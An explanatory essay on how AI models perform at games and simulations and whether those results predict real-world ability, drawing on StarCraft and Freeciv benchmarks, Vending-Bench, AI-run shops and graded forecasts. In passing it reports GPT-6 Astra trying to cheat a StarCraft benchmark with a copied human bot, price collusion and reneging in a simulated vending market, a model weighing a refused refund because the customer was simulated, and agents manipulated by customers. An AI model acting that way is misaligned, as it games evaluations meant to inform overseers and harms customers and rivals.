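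Amber Eye, a specialist program, trained on 13.8 million games and then won 90 of 100 at the top difficulty. With only 100 games, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 95%, so it may be no better than the top human players. If a game takes an hour, Amber Eye has practiced on nearly 14,000 times as many games as a person with a thousand hours of play.

### Finishing Pokémon

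The *Pokémon* games test persistence more than tactical skill. The player explores a large world, catches and trains creatures, and must keep track of where to go next for dozens of hours. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had made forecasts about such games for 2026, and she reviewed the results that August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of the same game, in about 50 hours.

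Cotra thinks games are interesting mainly because they show whether an agent can try things out and improve over several hours. Fable's 50 hours did not seem far from what a typical ten-year-old would need. But Cotra argues that it is fairest to compare how much computation, rather than time, a person and a model each use to reach the same level.

Cotra puts a child's brain at about 10^15 basic calculations per second and a leading model at perhaps 4 × 10^11 per token. If the child also takes 50 hours, the comparison works out as follows:

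child: 10^15 × 180,000 seconds = 1.8 × 10^20 calculations

model: 1.8 × 10^20 ÷ (4 × 10^11) = 450 million tokens

The model would therefore use less computation than the child unless it processed more than 450 million tokens, or 2,500 per second. Models write far more slowly than that, so Cotra concludes that Claude seems much more efficient than the child at learning the game. But the result depends on how much the model reads. Over 112,000 steps, the limit would be about 4,000 tokens per step, and software that made the model reprocess a long history at each step could easily exceed it.

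The estimate for the brain is also very uncertain, and Cotra's calculation leaves out both the child's first ten years and the model's training before the game began. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar point about driving in a comment quoted in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. He agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of practice with a self-driving system's training, because the teenager also has years of life experience.

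That is reasonable for measuring how fast each one learns on the spot, as long as neither already knows the game. *Pokémon Red* is a poor choice for this because players have been writing walkthroughs for it since the 1990s, and a model has probably read many of them. The two completions are good evidence that models can now pursue a goal for a very long time, but weak evidence that they learned the game by playing it. Cotra's comparison would be a better test of learning with *Earthborne Rangers*, which has few guides for a model to remember.

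For the same reason, Cotra's harder forecast concerned the sequel to *Slay the Spire* rather than the original. In August, the best result Cotra cited for the sequel came from a project that used software built for the game. Its agents won six of ten runs at the easiest setting and none of 21 runs two levels higher. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the hardest setting in Epoch AI's tests. That is a large change for two months, though the setups differed, so the improvement does not come only from better models.

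### StarCraft in real time

*StarCraft: Brood War* is another old and well-documented game, but it is played in real time. Both sides gather resources, build bases and raise armies at the same time, so the opponent can keep acting while a player spends 30 seconds on a decision.

In *Brood War Bench*, Ben Swerdlow ran 171 live matches between language-model agents. Each model played 18 matches at each reasoning-effort setting. The table shows the wins for the two models whose results Swerdlow lists at three settings.

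| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 13 | 11 |

Swerdlow observed that older models tended to treat the game as if it were turn-based, and lost their bases while they were thinking. Newer models sometimes made the same mistake but were much more aware that thinking used up game time. The table is consistent with this, since more thinking seems to have helped GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-5.6 Sol. With only 18 matches per setting, though, even the difference between 14 and 18 wins could be chance (p = 0.10).

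In an extreme case, Grok 4.6 produced 11,138 tokens of reasoning in a 43-minute match but issued only six batches of commands and never built a combat unit.

OpenAI's agents often exploited slow-thinking opponents by sending a worker across the map to harass their base. The opponent would spend dozens of seconds deciding how to respond. OpenAI's agents were much worse at building up an army. Some divided the work among several copies of the model, but the copies barely communicated, so the one in charge of the army sent each new unit straight into battle while the others were planning a larger force. The agents coordinated their attacks much better when Swerdlow helped direct them.

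After watching the matches, Swerdlow judged that no model played above beginner level, and that a human beginner who built cannons beside the enemy's base would have won every match. No people competed, so the comparison was not tested. The matches do show the limits of recall. Players have discussed *Brood War* strategy online for more than 25 years, and the models have probably read much of that discussion, yet they sent their units into battle one at a time, which beginner guides warn against.

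### Writing a StarCraft program in an hour

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (Kai McPheeters, 2026) gives each model one hour to write a bot, a program that plays *Brood War* for it, so the model does not have to think during the match. The model starts with a bot that only mines, the source code of three simple demonstration bots, and two standard software libraries. It can play practice games and read reports on them, but it cannot search the internet.

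Each model goes through this five times. The five finished bots play ten competitive bots written by people and the three demonstration bots, with 18 games against each opponent. The model's score is the average win rate. GPT-6 Astra was clearly first. GPT-6.1 Sol came second, at just over a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's cost. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with scores between 37 and 39. But GPT-6 Astra's bots won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written bots. People have refined those bots for far longer than an hour, so the result does not show what the model could do with more time.

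The number of practice games a model played against the seven strongest opponents best predicted its score. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon began playing them early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. The weaker models rarely or never did. The three models' approach looks like the opposite of what models did in *Earthborne Rangers* in July, when they stuck to familiar decks even though failed experiments carried no penalty.

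Practising against stronger opponents may not be what improves results, because a more capable model may both choose stronger opponents and write better code. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 while practising almost entirely against weak bots. McPheeters could test the effect by giving the same model only weak opponents in some runs and only strong ones in others.

The benchmark also lacks a run without practice like Epoch AI's, so a high score could come from what a model learned during the hour or from skill at C++, the programming language it has to use. Scores correlate with results on olympiad programming problems in C++, which suggests that existing skill matters a lot. If models also submitted a bot before their first practice game, comparing it with their final bot would show how much they had learned.

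The software around the model may affect the ranking here too. In the first version, *StarSkirmish Bench* (2026), every model used the same software at a high but not maximum reasoning level, and Claude Opus 5.5 practically tied with GPT-6 Astra for first place. In the second, each model used its own developer's software, nearly always at maximum reasoning, and Opus 5.5 fell well behind. The scoring method and some of the opponents also changed, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

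A model can also get a good bot by copying one, without learning the game. Lane (2026) reports in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* that GPT-6 Astra tried to gain an advantage at *StarCraft* by taking a bot that a person had written. That bot might have won many games, but the wins would have measured the skill of the person who wrote it.

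## Whether game results predict performance outside games

A model that legitimately learns to win a game may still be no better at anything else. The claim that skill at games transfers can mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Models that are good at games are also good at other things | Scores for many models in both places, with an allowance for general ability |
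| Training on games improves other skills | The same model before and after training, compared with copies that trained on something else |
| Behavior in a simulation matches behavior in the real setting | The same models, with the same tools, at work in both |

Any of these three claims can be true while the others are false. If larger models are better at both chess and tax returns, a company could use chess ratings to choose a model to prepare its tax returns, even if extra chess training didn't make a model better at preparing them. And a model that does well with simulated clients might do badly with a real client who is missing half the receipts. The differences that critics list between games and the world are reasons to doubt all three claims.

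### Forecasting the rest of a Freeciv game

*ForecastBench-Sim* compares models' forecasts about a strategy game with forecasts about real events. The models do not play the game. In the June 2026 version, Freeciv's built-in players play 60 turns. Software then writes a report of roughly 300 lines on each civilization's cities, treasury, technologies and history, and the models use it to predict what will happen by turns 90 to 270. In one game, a civilization called the Komi had 19 cities at turn 60, and forecasters could be asked whether it would have more than 25 at turn 240. The software then continues the game and scores the answers, so results do not take months.

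For yes-or-no questions, the score is:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Nine models' average scores ranged from 0.220 (GPT-5.1) to 0.313 (Gemini 2.5 Flash), so Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than if it had always answered 50%. The average across all nine was 0.205 on forecasts for turn 90 and 0.264 on forecasts for turn 270. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about the turn-60 position, so misreading the report was not the main problem.

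Ten people also answered 24 questions about quantities such as the size of a treasury by assigning probabilities to five ranges. Their combined forecast had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from giving each range equal probability. The trial was small and the models answered different questions, so it doesn't show whether people or models forecast better.

Across 30 models, those that scored higher on the Freeciv questions also tended to score higher on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about real events. The correlation was 0.43, or 0.63 for Freeciv questions about turn 90. But the Freeciv scores also had a correlation of 0.48 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, so both kinds of forecasting may reflect a model's general capability.

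### Allowing for general ability

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores are related among models of equal general ability. If G is the game score, O the score outside the game and A general ability, the formula is:

partial correlation = (r(G,O) − r(G,A) × r(O,A)) ÷ √((1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(O,A)²))

Suppose game scores and scores outside games have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of 0.85 with general ability. Their partial correlation, controlling for general ability, is then only 0.28. If each has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, the partial correlation is close to zero.

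The November 2026 version of *ForecastBench-Sim* makes this adjustment. It covers 24 models and adds a city-building game and a simulated epidemic alongside Freeciv. The table compares the models' combined results with three leaderboards for real-world forecasting.

| Leaderboard | Correlation | After allowing for general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus FutureEval | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Prophet Arena | 0.86 | 0.67 |
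| ForecastBench | 0.37 | −0.25 |

All three adjusted figures are too uncertain to rule out zero. The simulated worlds are useful for guessing which model will forecast real events better, but a general index might be equally useful.

Of the three simulations, Freeciv also had the weakest correlation between scores and the Epoch index. On questions where the true probability was between 5% and 95%, the correlation was only 0.18, compared with 0.80 for the city-building game. No model beat a rule that used the average probability for matching questions in the other Freeciv games. However, the rule had an advantage because the models were not given the results of those games.

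The researchers also found that models set the 75th percentile of their forecasts too low both in the game and in the real world, a shared mistake that is harder to attribute to general ability. The true figure should exceed the 75th percentile at most 25% of the time. It did so 56% of the time when models forecast Freeciv 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time on historical records of measles in the United States at 20 weeks ahead. This may be a particular weakness in forecasting growth, since most of the Freeciv quantities grow strongly after turn 60 and measles outbreaks can also grow quickly.

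More capable models may also be worse at some forecasts. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion study on the same kind of Freeciv games, concludes in its subtitle that they do worse "when it matters most". In one result, civilizations' late-game treasuries fell below the forecasts' 10th percentile about half the time. A buyer who worries mainly about sudden collapses should therefore test for them directly.

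### Which games go with which abilities

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) compares eight models' results at popular video games with their results on 20 other benchmarks to find links between particular games and skills. Models that did well at *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes, tended to do well at maths and coding. Those that did well at *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game, tended to do well on language tests.

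Eight models are too few to establish links between game results and benchmark scores. The correlation analysis compares five games with 20 benchmarks, and about five of those 100 pairs would look statistically significant even if no game were related to any benchmark. The researchers also used the models' scores in five subjects to predict their ranking in each game. The predictions fitted *Sokoban* closely (r = 0.93) but not the number puzzle *2048* (r = 0.25). However, a formula with five adjustable weights and a constant can fit eight models well by chance.

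Game scores can also reflect how well a model reads the screen. Without software to help them read the screen and remember past moves, models failed to beat random play in 40% of runs.

Even if game results reliably correlate with performance elsewhere, they show only which model is better, not how good it is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s. Yet both companies' models played *StarCraft* like beginners in the matches Swerdlow ran that autumn. GPT-6 Astra came first, so the matches may have ranked the models sensibly while giving a very poor idea of what they could do elsewhere.

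Time pressure is probably part of the reason. A model can work on a proof for as long as its developer will pay for, but a *StarCraft* match continues while the model thinks.

### Training language models on games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on three short games, then tested them on academic questions to find out whether the games had taught them anything useful. The games were tic-tac-toe, a simple trading negotiation and Kuhn poker, in which each player gets one card from a deck of three. The training included no maths problems.

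The models learned by self-play, which reinforced the reasoning they had written as well as their moves. The reward allowed for the advantage of playing a particular side:

adjusted reward = result − recent average result for that side of that game

A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and training subtracts the average result for the player's position from each score. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, the second averages −0.4, so a win earns the first player 0.6 and the second player 1.4. Without this adjustment, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning, and its scores on general reasoning fell.

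The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks, mostly in maths. For comparison, the researchers trained copies of each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
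| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Liu and colleagues also varied the opponent. Playing against an opponent that moved at random did not improve reasoning. This check matters because even meaningless rewards may bring out abilities that a model already has. A model that always played against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to 62.5% of them, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues think it learned to exploit one opponent, whereas self-play kept getting harder.

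The gains are therefore real, but they may have little to do with strategy. The three models that gained most were base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The two models already trained to do so gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4%, almost as high as training on all three games, although a three-card game seems unlikely to contain much general strategy.

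Results on other games suggest the same thing. Across the three training games and three new ones, the base model won 18.7% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the version trained on all three training games won 59.5%. But an instruction-tuned model without this game training won 57.6%. Other good training may teach a base model much of what the games did, such as how to finish a line of reasoning and give its answer in the right form.

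Liu and colleagues favor a more specific explanation, that models learn reasoning habits from games and then use them in maths. Late in training, an AI judge found case-by-case analysis in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. It found expected-value calculations, which are central to poker, in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions. These figures fit the explanation, but they don't show that the habits caused the higher scores.

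*lmgame-Bench* includes a similar experiment with a model that already followed instructions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers trained one copy on a small version of *Sokoban* and another on a small version of *Tetris*.

| Test | Before | After *Sokoban* | After *Tetris* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-stacking puzzles, text version | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Block-stacking puzzles, 2D version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
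| Simulated online shopping | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| School maths | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on *Sokoban* more than tripled the model's score on the 2D puzzles but did not help with the text version, so the model may have learned more about reading grids than about planning. The model also improved at online shopping, which is more surprising and more encouraging because shopping does not involve grids. It did not improve at maths, and it got worse at database queries.

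The maths results in *lmgame-Bench* and *SPIRAL* seem to conflict, but the model in *lmgame-Bench* already had instruction training and scored near 90% on the maths test, so it had less to gain. *SPIRAL* also cites ViGaL, a study in which training on visual games improved maths. ViGaL supports the general claim that training on games can improve maths, but it used different games and does not repeat the *SPIRAL* experiment.

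These games are far shorter than *Civilization*, and the models had at most eight billion parameters, so the results can't show whether training a leading model on a 300-turn game would make it a better planner. *ForecastBench-Sim* suggests training models to forecast simulated worlds, but says that any benefit for real forecasting "remains to be tested".

### A vending machine in software

Running a vending machine is one of the few tasks for which researchers have both a simulation and a real version. Backlund and Petersson, who founded the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, describe the simulation in *Vending-Bench* (2025). A language-model agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It searches for wholesalers, orders goods by email, sets prices and tells a software assistant when to restock. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies.

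A formula decides what customers buy:

units sold = usual sales × effect of price × effect of season and weather × effect of variety

For example, suppose a drink usually costs $2 and its sales fall by 1.5% for every 1% increase in price. At $2.20, the machine would sell 15% fewer of them. These customers respond to prices and variety, but they can't haggle, complain or lie.

Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In its shortest run, the model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, and failed to stock the machine. It then announced that it was closing the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 daily fee continued.

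### The real shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment, and employees could message the agent, nicknamed Claudius, on Slack. The shop lost money. The table compares failures in the original simulation with failures in this and later shops.

| Type of failure | In the simulation | In real shops |
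|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about the business | Tried to stock goods that had not arrived | Told customers to pay into an account that did not exist |
| Overreaction | Tried to report a $2 fee to the FBI | Called a delay in refunds a "nuclear" crisis |
| Poor stock control | Ordered new goods instead of using its stockroom | Made large unnecessary orders |
| Giving in to customers | Could not happen | Gave away discounts and goods |
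| Ignorance of the law | Not part of the test | Agreed to an illegal contract for onions |

The simulation predicted well the failures that an agent can produce by itself over a long run, but it didn't predict the most expensive problem, which came from customers talking to the agent. Claudius sold tungsten cubes at a loss because employees kept asking for them. It also agreed to stop giving discount codes, then started again within days.

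Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven office machines with more than $14,000 in total sales, none of which made a meaningful profit. One agent held a "happy hour" at which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck, and sold a customer $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It estimated that it owed goods worth about $493,000 and had received $40 in revenue. It later cancelled the orders.

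Many of these customers worked at AI companies and enjoyed tricking the agents, and Andon Labs usually saw several attempts a day at each location. Ordinary shoppers would probably cause smaller losses. But staff also regularly stepped in to help the agents, and an independent business could not count on that help.

Better models and procedures fixed part of the problem. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, in which the agent had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss became rare. But when an employee proposed agreeing in advance on a price for onions to be bought in January, the agent and its AI manager both accepted. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Someone else persuaded the agent that a colleague had been elected chief executive. Retail Customer Experience's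 *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom was also "quickly manipulated".

Agents running larger shops also made mistakes with physical goods and staffing. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of an agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. In San Francisco, an agent with $100,000 and a three-year lease hired staff successfully but made scheduling mistakes, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

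Outside the simulation, people can also prevent mistakes. The café's staff told the agent that the eggs would probably explode in the high-speed oven. The agent in San Francisco hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, so a bad decision by the agent can't cost them their wages.

The first office shop was a weaker test of dealing with suppliers, because Andon Labs secretly acted as the wholesaler. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Epoch AI notes that it builds on lessons from real deployments, so if it matches the shops better, that is partly because its designers already knew what had gone wrong in them.

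### Misconduct in a simulated market

Some bad behavior has shown up more clearly in simulation. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to rival vending machines and then sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The original office shops could not have revealed behavior like GPT-5.6 Sol's because they had no competitors to fix prices with.

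It is unclear whether the models would do the same in a real market. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk on the project, Petersson (2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable considered refusing a refund for a faulty item because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed. The model might treat a real customer better, but a model that suspects it is being tested might also behave better in the test than it would in a real shop.

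The simulation's rankings also seem to depend on more than general ability. Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than the older Opus 4.7, which surprised Petersson. He links the drop to Anthropic's removal of training meant to develop business skills. If that is right, a high score may partly reflect practice at similar tasks.

### How few cases can be compared

A proper test of whether the simulation predicts performance in a real shop would run the same models with the same tools in both. The published cases fall well short of this. The original *Vending-Bench* results include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the first office shop used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave it different tools, and had people restock the fridge.

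The Stockholm café comes closer to a comparison because Andon Labs replaced one model with another. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the café first and lost 6,000 (Petersson does not name the currency) over a few months. GPT-5.5 then seemed to do better. This agrees with the simulation, where GPT-5.5 ranked third and Gemini 3.1 Pro was not in the top three. But the two models faced different conditions, because Gemini ran the café during the unusual demand after the café's launch.

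Even under equal conditions, two models would finish in the predicted order half the time by luck. If five models each ran a shop, all five would finish in the predicted order by luck only 1 time in 120. That result would be much better evidence, but the test would require five similar shops and enough time to tell good management from short-term luck.

Simulated shops are much easier to add than real ones. *AutoVend* (2026) lists benchmarks that simulate online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket. Andon Labs helped run every real shop described above, so the evidence from real shops depends heavily on one company's choices. Shops are also a favorable case for real-world testing, because they are cheap to run and produce results within weeks. Government policy takes far longer to show results, and nobody can rerun the same period in a country with a different model to compare the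 two.

As a compromise, Andon Labs has tried copying a real business's records and continuing from that point in simulation. One of its AI-run radio stations, managed by Gemini, had played a song strongly associated with Nazi marches after a listener asked for it. Andon Labs copied the station and repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in more than half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did.

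Repeating an incident gives a rough estimate of how often it happens, although a model that refuses 25 times in a row could still comply up to about 11% of the time. Petersson also reports that agents with a real history seem less likely to notice that they are in a simulation, especially in the first few turns. But everyone the agent meets after the copy is made is simulated, so the method is better for measuring a known trick than for discovering new ones.

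## How predictions of what AI will not do have turned out

### The panel's two answers

Both panelists who answered Yudkowsky's question seem to have been right when their two years ended, around the beginning of 2019, but one of them would have been wrong if the deadline had been slightly later.

That panelist was "quite confident" that no technique would score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles. Yudkowsky cites a paper published within weeks of the panel that reported scores of up to 70%. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71% in February 2019. Later that year, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a model on WinoGrande, a collection of 44,000 similar puzzles, and it scored 90% on the original ones. The panelist was right about the next two years, but a model reached 90% within three.

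The other answer was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. No robot appears to have done this by 2019. Whether one has done it since depends on details the panelist left out, such as how many dishes the robot must put away and how often it may fail. A single careful demonstration would satisfy the panelist's wording.

Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* quotes much stricter terms from a bet that ran to the end of 2025. The robot had to wash the dishes, unload an ordinary dishwasher and stack everything in a cabinet, reliably and without breakages, in less than 120% of the time a person takes. Robots are probably still far from that standard. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that no humanoid robot in use is anywhere near 1% as productive as a human.

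### Eight predictions about GPT-4

In August 2022, about seven months before OpenAI released GPT-4, participants in *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do* made dozens of predictions, many with percentages. Some returned in 2023 to grade their own. The table covers eight of the predictions.

| GPT-4 will not be able to... | Confidence | GPT-4 in 2023 | Models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
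| Play an unseen board game as well as an average beginner | 90% | Probably couldn't | The best probably can, at one obscure game |
| Give today's date | 90% | Could, in ChatGPT | Can, if the software supplies it |
| Reverse a short string of text | 65% | Could, mostly | Can, by writing a program |
| Contribute to the core work of AI programming | 95% | No clear verdict | Can |
| Reliably count a word in a sentence, beyond single digits | Over 60% | No valid test | Can, by writing a program |
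| Write limericks that reliably rhyme and scan | 80% | Couldn't, in the forecaster's view | No comparable test |
| Recognize a picture made of typed characters | 85% | About one time in five | No comparable test |
| Run at a reasonable speed on a home gaming computer | Over 99% | Couldn't | GPT-4 still can't, but other models can |

If the stated percentages were well calibrated, between six and seven of these eight predictions should have held for GPT-4. Three held, two failed, and three are unclear, so the real number is between three and six. This is only weak evidence of overconfidence, because the eight predictions are a small sample from a long thread.

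### Why so many verdicts are unclear

The board-game prediction was about a game roughly as complex as chess that GPT-4 had never seen, with the rules explained in text or images. Nobody ran that comparison. The best evidence in the thread comes from a much simpler game, in which two players take turns removing one pebble or two adjacent ones from a two-by-two grid, and whoever takes the last pebble wins.

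GPT-4's answer, that the first player can always win, was wrong. The second player can always win by leaving either no pebbles or two on opposite corners, since no player can take both in one turn. One participant posted a later attempt as correct, but it contained the same mistake. A model that can't solve this game would probably struggle with a new one as complex as chess. But another participant asked how many people could learn such a game purely from conversation, and nobody knew.

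Epoch AI already expected the models of July 2026 to beat many newcomers at *Earthborne Rangers*, and the best models have since become much stronger at the game. However, their training data may have included something about it, so it does not quite match the prediction, which was about a game the models had not seen.

A related proposal in the thread used chess with one new rule, that a pawn may advance up to six squares on its first move. Its author was 90% confident that no AI would beat a human at this game within two years without having trained on it. The author had machine learning in mind, but the prediction said "no AI" and may have been wrong on the day it appeared. A programmer could have changed the pawn rule in a conventional chess program, which looks ahead without learning anything, and the program would probably have beaten most people.

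Whether the prediction about the date was correct depends on what "GPT-4" means. The person who made it lowered the probability from 90% to 80% after another participant pointed out that a rival model could already search the web. OpenAI then included the date in the text that ChatGPT receives, and the predictor conceded. GPT-4 without that text would not have known the date.

A few days before GPT-4 came out, the person who made the string-reversal prediction confirmed that they had about 80 characters in mind. GPT-4 then correctly reversed a 76-character sentence about a cat being sick on some new shoes. Bing Chat, which ran on a version of GPT-4, made two mistakes reversing the same sentence for one user and none for another. The forecaster called the prediction a miss.

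The limerick author judged GPT-4 more strictly. After accepting one limerick from Bing Chat, the author tried several more, found them "pretty good" but unreliable in rhythm, and counted the prediction as correct. Both verdicts might have been different if each author had judged the other's prediction.

The participant who made the 85% prediction about typed pictures tested it using GPT-4 in the paid version of ChatGPT. The model recognized perhaps 20% of the pictures, mostly very simple ones. Most people would not say that a model with this success rate can recognize typed pictures, but it recognized too many for "will not be able to" to be accurate.

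In the counting prediction, the author made an exception for single-digit numbers. Other participants replied with a sentence about lice and mice in which "all" occurs five times, and GPT-4 counted correctly. Since five is a single-digit number, this result could not disprove the prediction.

GPT-4 has never run on a home computer, because OpenAI did not release its weights. One participant still suggested that even this prediction might have failed, since Llama 7B, a small model from Meta, could run on one. The prediction covered only GPT-4, not other models with similar abilities, and anyone who took it to mean that no such model would run on a home computer for a long time would have been misled.

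### The 95% claims about AI programming

One participant made five claims about AI research and gave each a 95% probability of being true. The participant predicted, for example, that an AI researcher would consider all of GPT-4's ideas for improving itself very unlikely to work, and that GPT-4's feedback on a researcher's ideas would have no practical use.

Another participant objected to words like "every", because a model that makes enough suggestions will eventually make a good one. The author replied that "always" meant ten times out of ten, and that readers should lower the absolute statements from 100% to 99.5%. The two figures fit together. If one suggestion in 200 is useful, the chance that ten in a row are useless is:

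0.995^10 ≈ 95%

To check this, AI researchers would have had to judge hundreds of GPT-4's suggestions, and nobody in the thread did. The claims are false for later systems. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and revise programs, sped up part of the computation used to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on.

### Predictions that assumed today's methods

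Another participant predicted, without giving a percentage, that GPT-4 would get the middle digits wrong when it multiplied five-digit numbers. When simply told to work step by step, GPT-4 got 12,345 × 13,579 wrong. A different user then split the task into three prompts that made it check each partial product and add them one at a time, and it reached the correct answer, 167,632,755.

In the earlier thread *What will GPT-4 be incapable of*, a participant used the results of GPT-3 models of different sizes to estimate that five-digit multiplication would require about 400 trillion parameters, more than 2,000 times as many as GPT-3 had. The estimate assumed that models would change only in size. Better prompts, and later the use of calculators and programs, allowed far smaller models to solve the problem.

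A prediction about school science textbooks in the same thread was further off. Its author expected GPT-4 to correctly answer only 1% of the end-of-chapter questions that went beyond memory and definitions, and would have bet that it would get less than 10% right. One sample question was whether you would weigh the same on the sun as on Earth. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it reported that the model had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American students take for university credit.

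### Cotra's ten predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra's predictions are easier to judge than most of those in the GPT-4 threads. In January 2026, on Planned Obsolescence, she described an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She was about 80% confident that by the end of the year AI would be able to do the easier task, and equally confident that it would not be able to do the harder one. She allowed the AI a budget of roughly what a person would charge for the same work. If a test was too expensive to run, she would rely on the judgment of friends who know the technology well.

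On August 13, Planned Obsolescence published her interim scores.

| Area | Easier task | Status in August | Harder task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play *Pokémon* or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player's win rate at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
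| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video with at least two characters | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones that people buy | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey* | Not done |
| Maths | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

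In the video and game-design tasks, the AI had to work from a single paragraph of instructions.

Cotra did much of the scoring with two AI models, Fable and Sol. Fable answered that an AI had probably organized a birthday party somewhere without anyone documenting it. Sol disagreed, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. Fable also initially scored the four-minute video as done, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

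It can be hard to confirm whether AI can do an ordinary task, such as planning a child's party. Cotra thought that AI might already be able to plan one, but that setting up the software could be more trouble and expense than the party is worth. She took the lack of news about an AI planning a wedding from start to finish as evidence that it hadn't happened, because plenty of people would pay for an AI wedding planner and she would "definitely" have heard about the first such wedding.

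The maths paper was ambiguous for a different reason. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with software-checked proofs or counterexamples. Several people told Cotra that the agents still could not explain their research well enough to write the paper themselves. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, so she considered the task done "in spirit".

### The game predictions in December

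The *Slay the Spire 2* task, unlike the *Pokémon* task, is still unsettled, partly because its wording changed. In January, Cotra compared the AI with a top player and allowed it some time to learn the game, as a person would have. In August, she compared it with a top player who had been playing for 50 hours. Both versions require that the AI use a generic scaffold, get no special training on the game and have no guides to it in its training data.

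Kaneko (2026), in *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生*, reports that the AI system AlphaDefect clears Slay the Spire 2 on the very difficult Ascension 10 setting about 80% of the time. This result does not count, because AlphaDefect's developers trained it specifically for the game, over 14.2 billion decisions.

The best result Epoch AI has reported for a general model is GPT-6 Astra's 35% at the hardest setting, compared with an estimated 95% for top players. The prediction, as worded in January, therefore still held in early December.

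The August wording is harder to judge. Nobody seems to have measured how often a top player wins after only 50 hours, or about 50 games if each takes an hour, and the rate could be well below 95%. Testers would also need to know whether GPT-6 Astra had read guides to the game, which had been out for months when Epoch AI ran its tests.

### What a pair of predictions adds

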